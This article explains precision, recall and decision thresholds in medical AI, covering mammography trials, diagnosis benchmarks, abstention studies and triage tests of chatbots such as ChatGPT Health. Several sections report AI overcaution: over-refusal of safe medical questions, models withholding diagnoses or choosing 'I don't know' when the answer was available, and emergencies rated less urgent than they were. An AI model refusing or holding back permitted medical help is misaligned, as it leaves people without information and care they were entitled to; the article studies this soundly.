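Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report that sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Precision rose as well, according to the trial's earlier results in Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Radiologists called back 1,110 women in the AI group and found cancer in 338 of them, or 30%. In the standard group they called back 1,027 and found cancer in 262, or 26%. False alarms were almost equal, at 772 and 765. (Radiologists call these callbacks "recalls", which has nothing to do with recall as a measure.)

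The gain in sensitivity is less solid than the percentages suggest. The researchers counted a cancer as missed if it came to light between screenings or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI (about 82 cancers) and 1.76 without (about 93), and the difference was not statistically significant. Most of the rise in sensitivity therefore came from the 76 extra cancers that radiologists found at screening. Two randomly assigned groups of this size should have had similar numbers of cancers, so without AI, some of the extra ones would probably have stayed unnoticed until a later screening or longer. The trial shows that radiologists with AI found more cancers with practically no more false alarms, but it is less certain how many harmful misses they prevented.

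In the trial, sensitivity was also below average for women with extremely dense breasts. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that it rose from 60% to 71.1% with AI, which was still lower than the average for all women screened without AI.

### Cautious or weak?

A model with low recall may distinguish ill people from healthy ones well but have a strict threshold, or it may distinguish them poorly. Developers can correct the first problem by lowering the threshold, but in the second case this mostly adds false alarms.

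Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, separates the two. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, apply it to 44 language models and the decision whether to act. The theory uses two measures:

d′ = z(recall) − z(false positive rate)

c = −½ × [z(recall) + z(false positive rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. The first measure, d′, is discrimination. Researchers in this field call it "sensitivity", but it is not the same as recall. The second, c, is the criterion, and a higher value means more caution. The table compares an invented weak model with the headache model at three thresholds.

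| | Found | False positives | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headache model, 60% group only | 30 | 20 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Headache model, 20% and above | 60 | 140 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Headache model, 5% and above | 90 | 710 | 2.7 | 0.1 |
| Weak model | 30 | 570 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

The headache model at its strictest threshold and the weak model both have a recall of 30%. If the developer lowered the headache model's threshold until it produced 570 false positives, as many as the weak model, it would find about 83 of the 100 serious cases, compared with the weak model's 30. The headache model's d′ changes a little between thresholds because its scores don't follow the normal curves that the formulas assume, but c changes far more.

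Dong and colleagues give a real example from a test of when a model should call an outside tool, such as a search engine. Two small models, Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini, were about equally good at telling cases that needed the tool from cases that didn't, with balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. But Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it in most cases, including many where it should not have.

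Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) found a similar separation in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*. They gave four models the records of 768 women and asked whether each woman's risk of diabetes was high or low. A simple classifier could recover the risk from the models' internal activity about equally well for all four (AUROC 0.81 to 0.83), but the models' answers differed more, with recall from 88% to 98% and false positive rates from 51% to 72%. All four leaned towards answering "high", so language models do not always lean towards leaving a condition unreported.

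Researchers already compare mammography software with radiologists at matched specificity. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, they set the software's threshold to match the 97.6% specificity of the first radiologist to read each scan. At that threshold, sensitivity was 68.3% for the software and 68.6% for the radiologists, so neither was noticeably better at distinguishing scans with cancer from those without.

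Two systems with equal recall can still find different people. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* made the same kind of comparison on 249,402 Danish screenings. At matched specificity, the software found 1,273 of 2,033 cancers and the first radiologists found 1,291. Of the cancers that came to light only after screening, the software found 117 and the radiologists found 39, but the software found fewer of the cancers that the screening programme had caught. Because they miss different cancers, radiologists and software may find more together than either does alone.

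Chatbots are harder to test because their instructions affect how cautious they are. In *Represented but misread* (2026), researchers asked models whether AI had written various texts, and changed only the share of AI texts stated in the prompt, from 20% to 80%. The criterion, which is how much evidence a model needs before it says yes, moved by 1.19 on average, while d′, which measures how well it tells the two kinds of text apart, moved by 0.14. So a chatbot with low recall under one set of instructions may not have low recall under another.

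To test whether a model misses conditions because its reporting threshold is high or because it is worse at identifying who is ill, testers should keep the cases and instructions the same and ask for a probability for every relevant condition, including those the model would normally leave out. They can then lower the threshold and compare the model's recall with another model's, or a doctor's, at the same false positive rate. If recall is now similar, the high threshold explains the earlier gap. If the model still finds fewer of the ill people, it is worse at distinguishing them from people without the condition at that false positive rate.

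## Why do some language models hold back a diagnosis?

In 2024, Google's Gemini was a clear example of a model with high precision and low recall. Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini and four OpenAI models on 50 common illnesses, such as colds and seasonal allergies, in a study published in *Digital Diagnostics*. Gemini was right 97% of the time when it named an illness, but it identified only 69% of the illnesses. All five models are now out of date, so the scores are of historical interest, but the study's scoring rules still make it possible to estimate how often each model gave no answer.

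### Fifty common illnesses

The researchers took symptom lists from the websites of health organisations such as the Mayo Clinic and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. They gave every model the same 50 lists, one illness at a time. Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2024) printed the full prompt in the first version of the paper. It asked for "the only one disease" that closely matched the symptoms, as a single word without explanation, and for a confidence level of low, medium or high. The researchers checked the answers by hand. The journal version gives these results:

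| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| o1 Preview | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Gemini | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

The first version covered only three of the models and gave GPT-4 slightly lower scores, with a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.91. Gemini's precision and recall were the same in both versions.

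The researchers wrote that Gemini "opts for certainty over breadth" and might overlook some conditions as a result. They still recommended it for high-stakes diagnosis, including complex or rare diseases, because a wrong diagnosis can do serious harm in those cases.

### Counting the unanswered questions

The researchers counted a wrong answer as both a false positive and a false negative, and a missing answer as a false negative only, then added up the counts for each model. Each patient had one condition and each model gave at most one answer, so precision and recall could differ only because of missing answers. Dividing recall by precision therefore estimates the share of questions a model answered. The result suggests that Gemini answered about 71% of them, while the same calculation gives 93% to 98% for the other four models.

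Applied to 50 illnesses, the published scores imply roughly these counts:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 46 | 2 | 2 |
| o1 Preview | 46 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 43 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemini | 35 | 1 | 14 |

These counts are an inference, although the researchers say that Gemini made fewer predictions overall. They can't all be exact, because no whole number out of 50 gives a recall of 0.69, 0.85 or 0.91. Gemini's three scores would fit 34 right, 1 wrong and 14 unanswered out of 49 illnesses, so the researchers may have left one out. The counts are worth checking against the public GitHub dataset linked in the article before anyone relies on them.

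The scores do not show why Gemini left so many questions unanswered. It may have declined to give medical advice, found no disease that met the prompt's requirement to match "closely", or replied with something the researchers did not count as a diagnosis.

### Was Gemini the right choice for high stakes?

By these counts, choosing Gemini over GPT-4 would avoid one wrong diagnosis and lose 11 correct ones. Gemini would be the better choice only if a wrong diagnosis did more than 12 times as much harm as no diagnosis. That might be true for a doctor who will examine the patient anyway, since a missing suggestion does little harm and a wrong one could mislead the doctor. It is less likely to be true for someone at home deciding whether to see a doctor.

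Gemini made about one error in 36 answers and GPT-4 about two in 48. With so few answers, the true precision of either model could be as low as about 85%, so even Gemini's one avoided error may be due to chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for GPT-4's 11 additional correct answers.

The recommendation also rests on a test that included no serious or rare diseases. Gupta, Singh and colleagues excluded cancer, citing ethical concerns and the limits of the models. Every prompt listed textbook symptoms of a real illness, so the test could not measure how often a model would diagnose a disease in a healthy person. A precision of 0.97 is therefore weak evidence of how well a tool would work for the general public. *LLMs in Disease Diagnosis* (2025), a later study of chronic conditions, reports lower accuracy, at 76% for DeepSeek R1 and 72% for OpenAI's o3-mini. It tested different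 models, so the harder diseases may not explain the whole difference.

o1 Preview rated its confidence "high" for every answer, including the three or so that were wrong. Its confidence levels therefore could not have helped users tell good answers from bad ones, and a developer could not have used them as a threshold.

### Refusals are now rare

A model may leave out a diagnosis because it refuses to discuss the subject. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and this training can make them refuse harmless ones too. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) calls this over-refusal and cites earlier work that found it with safe medical questions. *CLINIC* (2025) tests for it with safe questions that contain alarming words, such as a request to define a lethal dose of morphine.

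Language models now rarely refuse outright to answer questions in medical tests. *HealMed* (2026) asked four models open-ended medical questions in nine languages and collected 400 replies from each model in each language.

| Model | Refused |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.06% |
| o4-mini | 0.03% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0% |

GPT-4o's rate amounts to about 16 refusals, 14 of them in Swahili or Zulu. None of the four models refused a question in English. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to look for refusals in 1,600 medical answers from several models and found none, although some of the questions were potentially hazardous.

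A low refusal rate does not guarantee high recall. *HealMed* counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained nothing of substance. If a user reported a headache and the chatbot advised only rest and painkillers, *HealMed* would not count the reply as a refusal, even though it named no condition.

### Rewards for guessing

How often a model answers also depends on how developers score it during training and testing. Suppose a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess can then raise the model's score but never lower it. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in a 2025 paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, that most tests score answers this way and so encourage models to guess.

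A penalty for wrong answers changes the best policy. If a wrong answer costs k points and "I don't know" earns nothing, the model should answer only when

probability of being right > k / (1 + k)

If a wrong answer loses one point, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. If a wrong answer loses nine points, it should answer only when it is more than 90% sure, and the headache model would flag nobody at that threshold.

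*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) shows how training a model to abstain can lower its recall. The researchers asked Granite, a model trained this way, what a vaccine vial monitor (a label that changes colour with heat) indicates. Granite chose "I don't know" on the grounds that the question lacked context. The researchers present this as a success, but the correct answer was one of the options, so a test of recall would count the response as a miss.

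Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, describe the opposite problem, in which models answer when they should abstain. They attribute this to training on human feedback, which is meant to make models helpful but can also make them too ready to comply with requests. This is plausible, but they did not compare models with and without this training.

When a model does not get a question right, it has either answered wrongly or declined to answer. Its guessing rate is the share of these questions that it answered wrongly. By the counts inferred above, the 2024 version of Gemini guessed on about one of the 15 illnesses it did not identify, and GPT-4 guessed on about two of the four it did not identify.

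The guessing rate affects precision but doesn't measure recall. Suppose two models each get 100 questions right and fail to get another 100 right. A model with a guessing rate of 60% would answer 60 of those wrongly and decline the other 40, so its precision would be about 63%. A model with a rate of 5% would give five wrong answers and have a precision of about 95%. Both would have a recall of 50%. The rate also doesn't show how many of the declined questions a model would have got right if it had tried, which a developer would need to know to judge whether the model's caution was reducing its number of correct diagnoses.

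### Giving the model a way to abstain

Experiments suggest that models often abstain too little when the evidence is poor, and that the available options strongly affect how often they abstain. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions from medical exams and a clinical question bank. They gave some questions an option to abstain, removed important details from others, and made both changes to a further set. Adding the option generally increased the models' uncertainty more than removing the details did. Asking the models to reason step by step made little difference to how often they abstained.

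Human reviewers then judged a sample of questions with missing details and decided that abstaining was appropriate for 78% of them. The researchers compared the model's abstentions with these judgements. Precision was 71%, so the reviewers usually agreed when the model abstained. Recall was only 13%, so the model answered 87% of the questions where the reviewers thought it should have abstained. The sample may have been very small, because the percentages exactly match a set of 49 questions in which the reviewers wanted 38 abstentions and the model abstained seven times, five of them on questions where the reviewers agreed.

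The wording of the option matters too. Guo and colleagues tested 17 models on questions from which they had removed the correct answer, leaving three wrong answers and one way to abstain. On difficult cases published by the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, GPT-5.2's choice depended on what that option was called:

| Wording of the option | GPT-5.2 abstained |
|---|---|
| "None of the above" | about 50% |
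| "I don't know" | 25% |
| "I need assistance" | 20% |

Picking one of the four options at random would give 25% accuracy. When the researchers offered both "None of the above" and "I don't know", GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" in fewer than 1% of cases. On average, the 17 models chose "I don't know" in 5% of these cases and a wrong answer in 71%.

These results come from multiple-choice questions, and the journal's cases ask what a doctor should do next as well as which disease the patient has. A chatbot that can write freely might express doubt in other ways. Still, GPT-5.2's abstention rate changed by a factor of more than two when only the wording changed, so the rate is not a fixed property of a model.

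A model that lacks information can also ask for more. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) tested GPT 5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. Each model could name a diagnosis, ask for another piece of information or pass the case to a clinician. Yang and Wu showed the models 25%, 50%, 75% and all of the evidence for each of 50 synthetic patients from the DDXPlus dataset, which made 200 situations. The models could not determine how much evidence remained hidden.

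In 137 of the 200 situations, the three models did not all choose the same action. When they had all the evidence, Gemini gave a diagnosis in 92% of cases, while Qwen asked for more information in 50%, although none was left. GPT passed cases to a clinician more often than Gemini. Since all three had the same evidence, the differences must have come from the models themselves. Gemini 3.7 Flash was also very willing to give a diagnosis, unlike the Gemini of 2024, so a model's name is a poor predictor of how cautious later versions will be.

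Asking for more information did not clearly make Qwen more accurate. Qwen gave a diagnosis in 68% of 105 cases after receiving a fact it had chosen, compared with 57% after receiving a fact chosen at random. Yang and Wu consider this difference inconclusive, and they found no reliable improvement in the share of correct diagnoses. They also compared the three options with a simpler choice between diagnosing and abstaining. The extra options prevented some of Qwen's wrong diagnoses, but also some of its correct ones.

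According to *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), the goal is for a model to abstain where it is likely to be wrong and answer the rest, not simply to abstain more. Physicians grading clinical answers in the study abstained more often as the questions became harder, but not all of the models did. A model that abstained equally often on easy and hard cases would lose recall without gaining much precision.

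### Leaning towards "absent"

A model may also miss a disease by answering that the patient doesn't have it. *SUP-MIMIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models the measurements from patients' first 24 hours in intensive care and asked whether each patient had a particular diagnosis. All 13 were better at recognising when a diagnosis was absent than when it was present. The table shows results for five of them.

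| Model | Correct when the diagnosis was present | Correct when it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35% | 75% |
| Mistral-7B | 23% | 69% |

Yu and colleagues call this a bias towards "healthy" predictions. All the patients were in intensive care, so "healthy" means only that a patient did not have the diagnosis in question.

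Part of the bias comes from the threshold. When Yu and colleagues lowered it from 0.5 to between 0.43 and 0.48, recall rose by 10 to 15 percentage points, and GPT-4o's rose from 52% to 65%. They chose thresholds that make the two error rates equal, so GPT-4o should then also have been right for about 65% of patients without the diagnosis, down from about 85%. The same change in the headache tool's population would find 13 more of the 100 serious causes and add about 1,980 false alarms.

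Leaning towards "absent" can be sensible if most patients do not have the diagnosis. The study included sets in which half or all of the patients had it, and a model that answers as if the diagnosis were rare would do badly on those sets. The records may also have lacked the necessary evidence, because the diagnoses came from codes for the whole intensive care stay and some conditions may not have been apparent in the first 24 hours.

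Some of the published figures are also questionable. In one task, the models judged pairs of patients who had the same diagnosis. Mistral-7B reportedly was right about 16% of single patients but right about both patients in 28% of pairs. These figures cannot both be correct if they cover the same pairs, so the general pattern is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

Not all models hold back a diagnosis on every task. The four that Liu and colleagues tested on diabetes risk tended to answer "high".

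### Medical history the model never saw

A model can also leave out a diagnosis because it never received the evidence for it. Medical records are often too long to give to a model in full, so many tools first search the record and pass on only the passages that seem relevant. Suppose a user with a headache has an old scan report that mentions an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that can burst. If the search misses the report, the model may reasonably give bleeding around the brain a low probability, given what it received. Lowering the threshold would flag more people but would not restore the missing evidence.

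In *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor*, Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues (2026) argue that developers and clinicians pay too little attention to this problem. They use "recall" to mean the share of the important information in a patient's record that reaches the final answer, not the share of ill people a tool identifies. Information can be lost because the search doesn't find it, or because the model receives it but leaves it out.

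Clinicians can check a false statement more easily than an omission. If a tool invents a past heart attack, a link to the source can show that the record contains no such event. To find an omission, the clinician would have to read the whole record, which the tool was supposed to make unnecessary. Roberts and colleagues expect omissions to become relatively more important, because language models are improving faster than the search methods that supply their information. Many search systems still use BM25, the keyword-matching method that sometimes returned nothing in the earlier test of diagnostic codes.

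The evidence that people overlook omissions is limited but consistent. In an ongoing interview study by Roberts, all eight clinicians interviewed so far raised invented information as a concern. None had seriously considered omissions until the interviewer asked about them, but all eight then agreed that omissions were a significant concern. Roberts and colleagues know of no large study of how omissions by clinical AI tools affect patients. Such a study would be difficult because researchers would first have to establish what the tool had missed in each record.

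## How often do current models miss serious conditions in written test cases?

Written test cases make omissions easier to count, because doctors decide in advance what a good answer should contain. In tests published in 2026, models underrated the urgency of anywhere from zero to 85% of the most urgent cases. The tests differed in their models, but also in their cases, answer formats and scoring, any of which can change the result as much as the choice of model.

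### Advice that leaves things out

The most detailed count of omissions comes from Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*. They turned real questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists into 100 cases, changing details to protect the patients' privacy. They listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take in these cases, such as ordering a scan, starting a drug or sending the patient to an emergency department. Three physicians rated how appropriate each action was on a nine-point scale. A model makes an error of omission when it leaves out an action the physicians rated appropriate, and an error of commission when it recommends one they rated inappropriate.

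The main comparison in the latest version, from 2026, covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained an error that could have caused severe harm. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The models' recommendations were usually sound but left out important items, so nearly all the models had lower recall than precision.

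For comparison, the researchers scored a response that recommended nothing. It carried a risk of severe harm in 37% of cases, so the weakest model reduced that share by only about a third.

These are not rates of missed diagnoses. Failing to order an urgent scan may mean missing a bleed, but many of the omissions concerned follow-up or counselling. The grader, itself a language model, also tended to inflate the rates by counting an action as omitted if the response only implied it. The definition of severe harm lowers the rates, however, because an error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it that way. Most of the cases were puzzling but not urgent, and doctors wrote the questions.

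Having a doctor review a model's advice doesn't necessarily make it complete. Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study in which 101 American generalists each worked through six cases, some of them with GPT-5.4 available. The doctors did better with the model, but they often left out appropriate actions it had suggested, and they still scored lower than leading models working alone.

### Too much restraint and too little

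An earlier version of NOHARM scored models on "restraint", which the researchers describe as analogous to precision. A model with high restraint recommends few unwarranted actions. Across 176 models and combinations of models, those with more restraint tended to give less complete advice, and the safest had an intermediate level of restraint.

The trade-off between precision and recall would produce this pattern. A model that recommends very little omits necessary tests, while one that recommends almost everything includes some harmful treatments, so a safety score that counts both errors should peak between these extremes. Where the peak falls depends on how the score weights the errors, and in this version a severe error counted 25 times as much as a mild one.

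OpenAI's models appeared to sacrifice safety and completeness for restraint. The researchers tested this by giving models instructions that made them more or less restrained. Reducing restraint made GPT-5 safer but made Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash less safe, which is consistent with the two models starting on opposite sides of the peak. An instruction to mention more possibilities could therefore help one model and harm another. The general pattern is more useful than the positions of particular models, because GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are no longer current and the latest version's main results use precision and recall instead of restraint.

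### What an 80% failure rate counts

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (2026) reports a much higher figure. Rao, Esmail and colleagues tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case revealed the patient's history, examination and test results in stages, with questions along the way. The models often failed more than 80% of the questions about the differential diagnosis, but they usually got the final diagnosis right.

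The scoring accounts for much of the difference. Models had to select all the correct options from a list, and failed a question if they missed one or added an incorrect one. For example, if the correct options for a headache are migraine, meningitis and bleeding around the brain, a model that chooses only migraine fails because it misses two dangerous conditions. A model that chooses all three plus sinusitis also fails, even though it misses none.

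Small errors add up quickly under this rule. If a question has ten options and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all ten right only about 20% of the time, a failure rate of about 80%.

Rao and colleagues' other results fit this explanation. Each model's average accuracy across all questions was between 81% and 90%, on a score that appears to give partial credit. In their statistical analysis, accuracy was about 21 percentage points lower for differentials than for final diagnoses. That is a real weakness, but a much smaller one than one would expect from the failure rates. The final diagnosis was also an easier question because the models had seen more of the evidence by then.

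The researchers conclude that language models, unlike doctors, settle on a single answer too early instead of keeping several possibilities open. This may be right, but the failure rate is poor evidence for it because it does not distinguish lists that were too short from lists that were too long. The researchers also left the models' optional reasoning settings off, so the results may understate what the models can do. However, the cases are public, and some models may have seen them in training, which would inflate the results.

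### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested its triage, or advice on how urgently a person needs care. They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. They also varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether the message included a misleading comment such as a friend's reassurance. Across these variations, they collected 960 responses.

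Every prompt required the chatbot to choose one of four levels of urgency. Half of the responses were to cases with a single correct level:

| Correct advice | Responses | Correct | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35% | 65% too urgent |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | |
| Go to the emergency department | 64 | 48% | 52% not urgent enough |

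Under-triage means advising less urgent care than the case needs, and over-triage means advising more. The 52% under-triage rate received the most attention, but the 64 emergency responses came from only two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). A supplementary test added four textbook emergencies.

| Emergency | Responses | Under-triaged |
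|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 32 | 28 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 32 | 5 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta | 128 | 0 |

With the textbook cases included, the under-triage rate falls from 52% to 17%. Six emergencies are too few for either figure to be a good estimate of how many ChatGPT Health would miss in general. The difference between the figures is more informative, because it shows that the chatbot correctly triaged emergencies with a classic description but often under-triaged those where the danger lay in how the illness was likely to develop. In one asthma case, it wrote that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly raised, an early sign of failing breathing, but that this did not prove immediate respiratory failure.

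In cases where the physicians considered either the emergency department or a doctor's visit within 48 hours acceptable, the chatbot recommended the doctor's visit 73% of the time. The study did not count these answers as errors, but they show the same tendency to recommend less urgent care over the emergency department, across many more scenarios.

In mild cases, where the patient could have stayed at home, the chatbot recommended unnecessary appointments in 95% of responses when it had only symptoms and history, but in 34% when it also had test results. For a sore throat, a negative strep test eliminated the error. Most people typing at home have no test results, so the 95% figure is closer to their situation than the overall 65%. Test results did not help with the emergencies, where under-triage was slightly higher with them (56% vs. 47%), though the difference could easily be due to chance.

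Misleading comments from friends or relatives also affected the advice when two levels were acceptable. The recommendation shifted in 13% of these responses when such a comment was present and in 3% when it was not. Nearly all the shifted recommendations were still acceptable.

The chatbot also missed some mental health crises. ChatGPT Health has a banner that directs people at risk of suicide to a crisis line. The banner appeared in all 16 responses to a message from a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills. When the researchers added normal blood test results to the message, the banner appeared in none of the 16, although such results have no bearing on the risk of suicide. Across 14 versions of seven suicide scenarios, the banner appeared in only four. It appeared more reliably for patients who had no method in mind than for those who did.

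### Would a lower threshold help?

ChatGPT Health treated some cases as less urgent than they were and others as more urgent. Making all its advice more urgent would send more people with asthma attacks to hospital, but it would also send even more people with sore throats to unnecessary appointments.

However, the two errors occur at different thresholds. For the mild cases it over-triaged, the model mostly recommended a scheduled appointment and never the emergency department. A developer could therefore lower the threshold for recommending the emergency department and separately raise the one for recommending an appointment. Raising the appointment threshold would work only if the model could tell mild illnesses from more serious ones, and the symptoms-only results make that doubtful.

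*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) examined the emergency threshold using the same cases. The researchers asked models for the probability that each patient needed emergency care, and separately for a recommendation. One of the models was GPT-5-mini, on which ChatGPT Health reportedly ran. Every model's probabilities separated emergencies from other cases well, with an AUROC between 0.95 and 0.99. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it sent to hospital rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals.

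This suggests that ChatGPT Health's main problem with emergencies was a strict threshold, not an inability to recognise them. The threshold doesn't explain everything, because at the same false-alarm rate the product found fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed. Yamin and colleagues also couldn't test the product itself, because the January version was no longer available. The high AUROC also rests on the same two emergency scenarios. When the researchers added the textbook emergencies and the cases where physicians were unsure whether the patient needed the emergency department, AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.94.

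Without any special instructions, the newer models GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 caught between 94% and 100% of the emergencies, with false alarms in 12% to 28% of the other cases. ChatGPT Health caught 48%, with false alarms in about 10%. By default, all the models that Yamin and colleagues tested gave more weight to avoiding a missed emergency than to avoiding an unnecessary referral, but how much more varied widely between models and between reasoning settings of the same model.

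### Letter answers and free text

OpenAI responded that Ramaswamy and colleagues' study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, according to Pulse, a British medical news site. In March, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) argued more specifically, in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, that the prompts resembled an exam. The chatbot had to answer with a single letter from A to D and use only the information in the message, and it could not ask questions.

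To test the effect of the letters, the researchers described an asthma emergency to five models 25 times in each format, keeping the clinical details the same. The table shows how often each model recommended emergency care.

| Model | Letter required | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
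| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Three of the models handled a case correctly in their own words, but a test that required them to answer with a letter would have given them miss rates of 76% to 100% for that case.

The effect was much smaller across all 17 of the researchers' scenarios. Accuracy was 64% with exam-style prompts and 70% with messages written to sound like a patient's. Language models wrote the scenarios under a clinician's direction, and two of the tested models also graded the free-text answers. The researchers could not test ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in Australia.

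Their results with the original study's prompts are harder to reconcile with the table. Those prompts also required a letter, yet GPT-5.2 recommended the emergency department for all 16 versions of each case, asthma and ketoacidosis. Claude Opus 4.6, which had not been affected by the letter requirement before, did so for only 7 of the asthma prompts and 9 of the ketoacidosis prompts. When the researchers removed the exam-style instructions from the original prompts, some models improved and others got worse.

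The reply therefore shows that 52% is not a stable estimate of how often language models under-triage emergencies, but not that ChatGPT Health would have given the asthma patient better advice in an ordinary conversation. The original prompts asked for an explanation as well as a letter, and ChatGPT Health also played down the danger in its explanations, describing the attack in one as "not clearly life-threatening right now". If the letter alone had been the problem, the explanation should have recommended emergency care.

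In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise* (May 2026), Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues looked for the source of the format effect inside three small open models (two versions of Google's Gemma 3, plus Alibaba's Qwen3-8B). They gave each model 60 patient descriptions, with and without an instruction to choose a letter. While a model was processing a description, a simple classifier could identify emergencies from the model's internal activity almost perfectly in either format (AUROC 0.95 to 1.00). Just before the model chose a letter, the information about urgency was weaker, and the features the researchers had linked to medical content were inactive.

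These models seem to have represented how urgent a case was but lost some of that information when choosing an answer. Liu and colleagues' study of diabetes risk found a similar gap between models' internal representations and their answers. With patient-style messages, free text raised accuracy by about 17 percentage points for the smaller Gemma model but lowered it by 10 for the larger one and by about 7 for Qwen, although Qwen's drop could be chance. When answers differed between the two formats, they were usually one level of urgency apart.

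Free-text answers can also be hard to score. The larger Gemma model sometimes gave conditional advice, such as going to hospital only if blood pressure was above a certain level. This may be good advice, but it does not match a single letter, so a grader who must assign one has to guess what the patient would do.

### Emergencies one level too low

Researchers also have to decide whether advice that is one level too low counts as a miss. *IyawoBench v2.0* (Gabriel and Olawuyi, 2026) shows how much this matters. It tested three models on 200 invented patients with fever, based on statistics from Nigerian primary health centres. The models could recommend treatment at the centre, same-day referral to hospital, or immediate referral. Half of the patients needed immediate referral.

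The first version of the test counted an emergency as handled safely if the model did not keep the patient at the centre, and all three models scored 100%. The table uses a stricter standard that counts only immediate referrals. The ranges allow for mild cases that a model moved up by either one level or two.

| Model | Emergencies referred immediately | Other patients referred immediately | Recall | Precision |
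|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 of 100 | 51–70 of 100 | 100% | 59–66% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 of 100 | 34–43 of 100 | 100% | 70–75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 of 100 | 0–2 of 100 | 23% | 92–100% |

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, had high precision and low recall for emergencies. When it recommended immediate referral, it was almost always right, but it gave 77 of the 100 emergencies a less urgent referral. The lenient score did not reflect any of these errors, though a delay of several hours can be fatal in bacterial meningitis or sepsis.

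Gabriel and Olawuyi also ranked the models by the expected penalty for their errors, but the published penalties do not follow from the paper's own counts and weights. Under the "balanced" weights, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 should have an average penalty between 0.7 and 0.9 per patient, but the paper gives 1.91. The counts in the table are consistent with the accuracy figures and are safer to use.

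A larger test, *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026), found under-triage of the most urgent emergency department cases. It compared two triage tools on 10,030 cases from MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records. Both tools used a language model, and one also had a set of rules. Each tool rated cases on a five-level scale, with level 1 the most urgent.

| | Language model | Language model with rules |
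|---|---|---|
| Correct level | 57.5% | 42.8% |
| Less urgent than correct | 13.1% | 29.8% |
| More urgent than correct | 29.5% | 27.4% |
| Level 1 cases rated less urgent | 67.1% | 85.1% |

The tool with rules had more than twice as much under-triage as the other and almost as much over-triage. It is therefore a weaker tool, because one that was only stricter about flagging cases as urgent would have had much less over-triage. Both tools also did worse with sudden neurological symptoms, such as those of a stroke. One under-triaged 26% of these cases and the other 58%.

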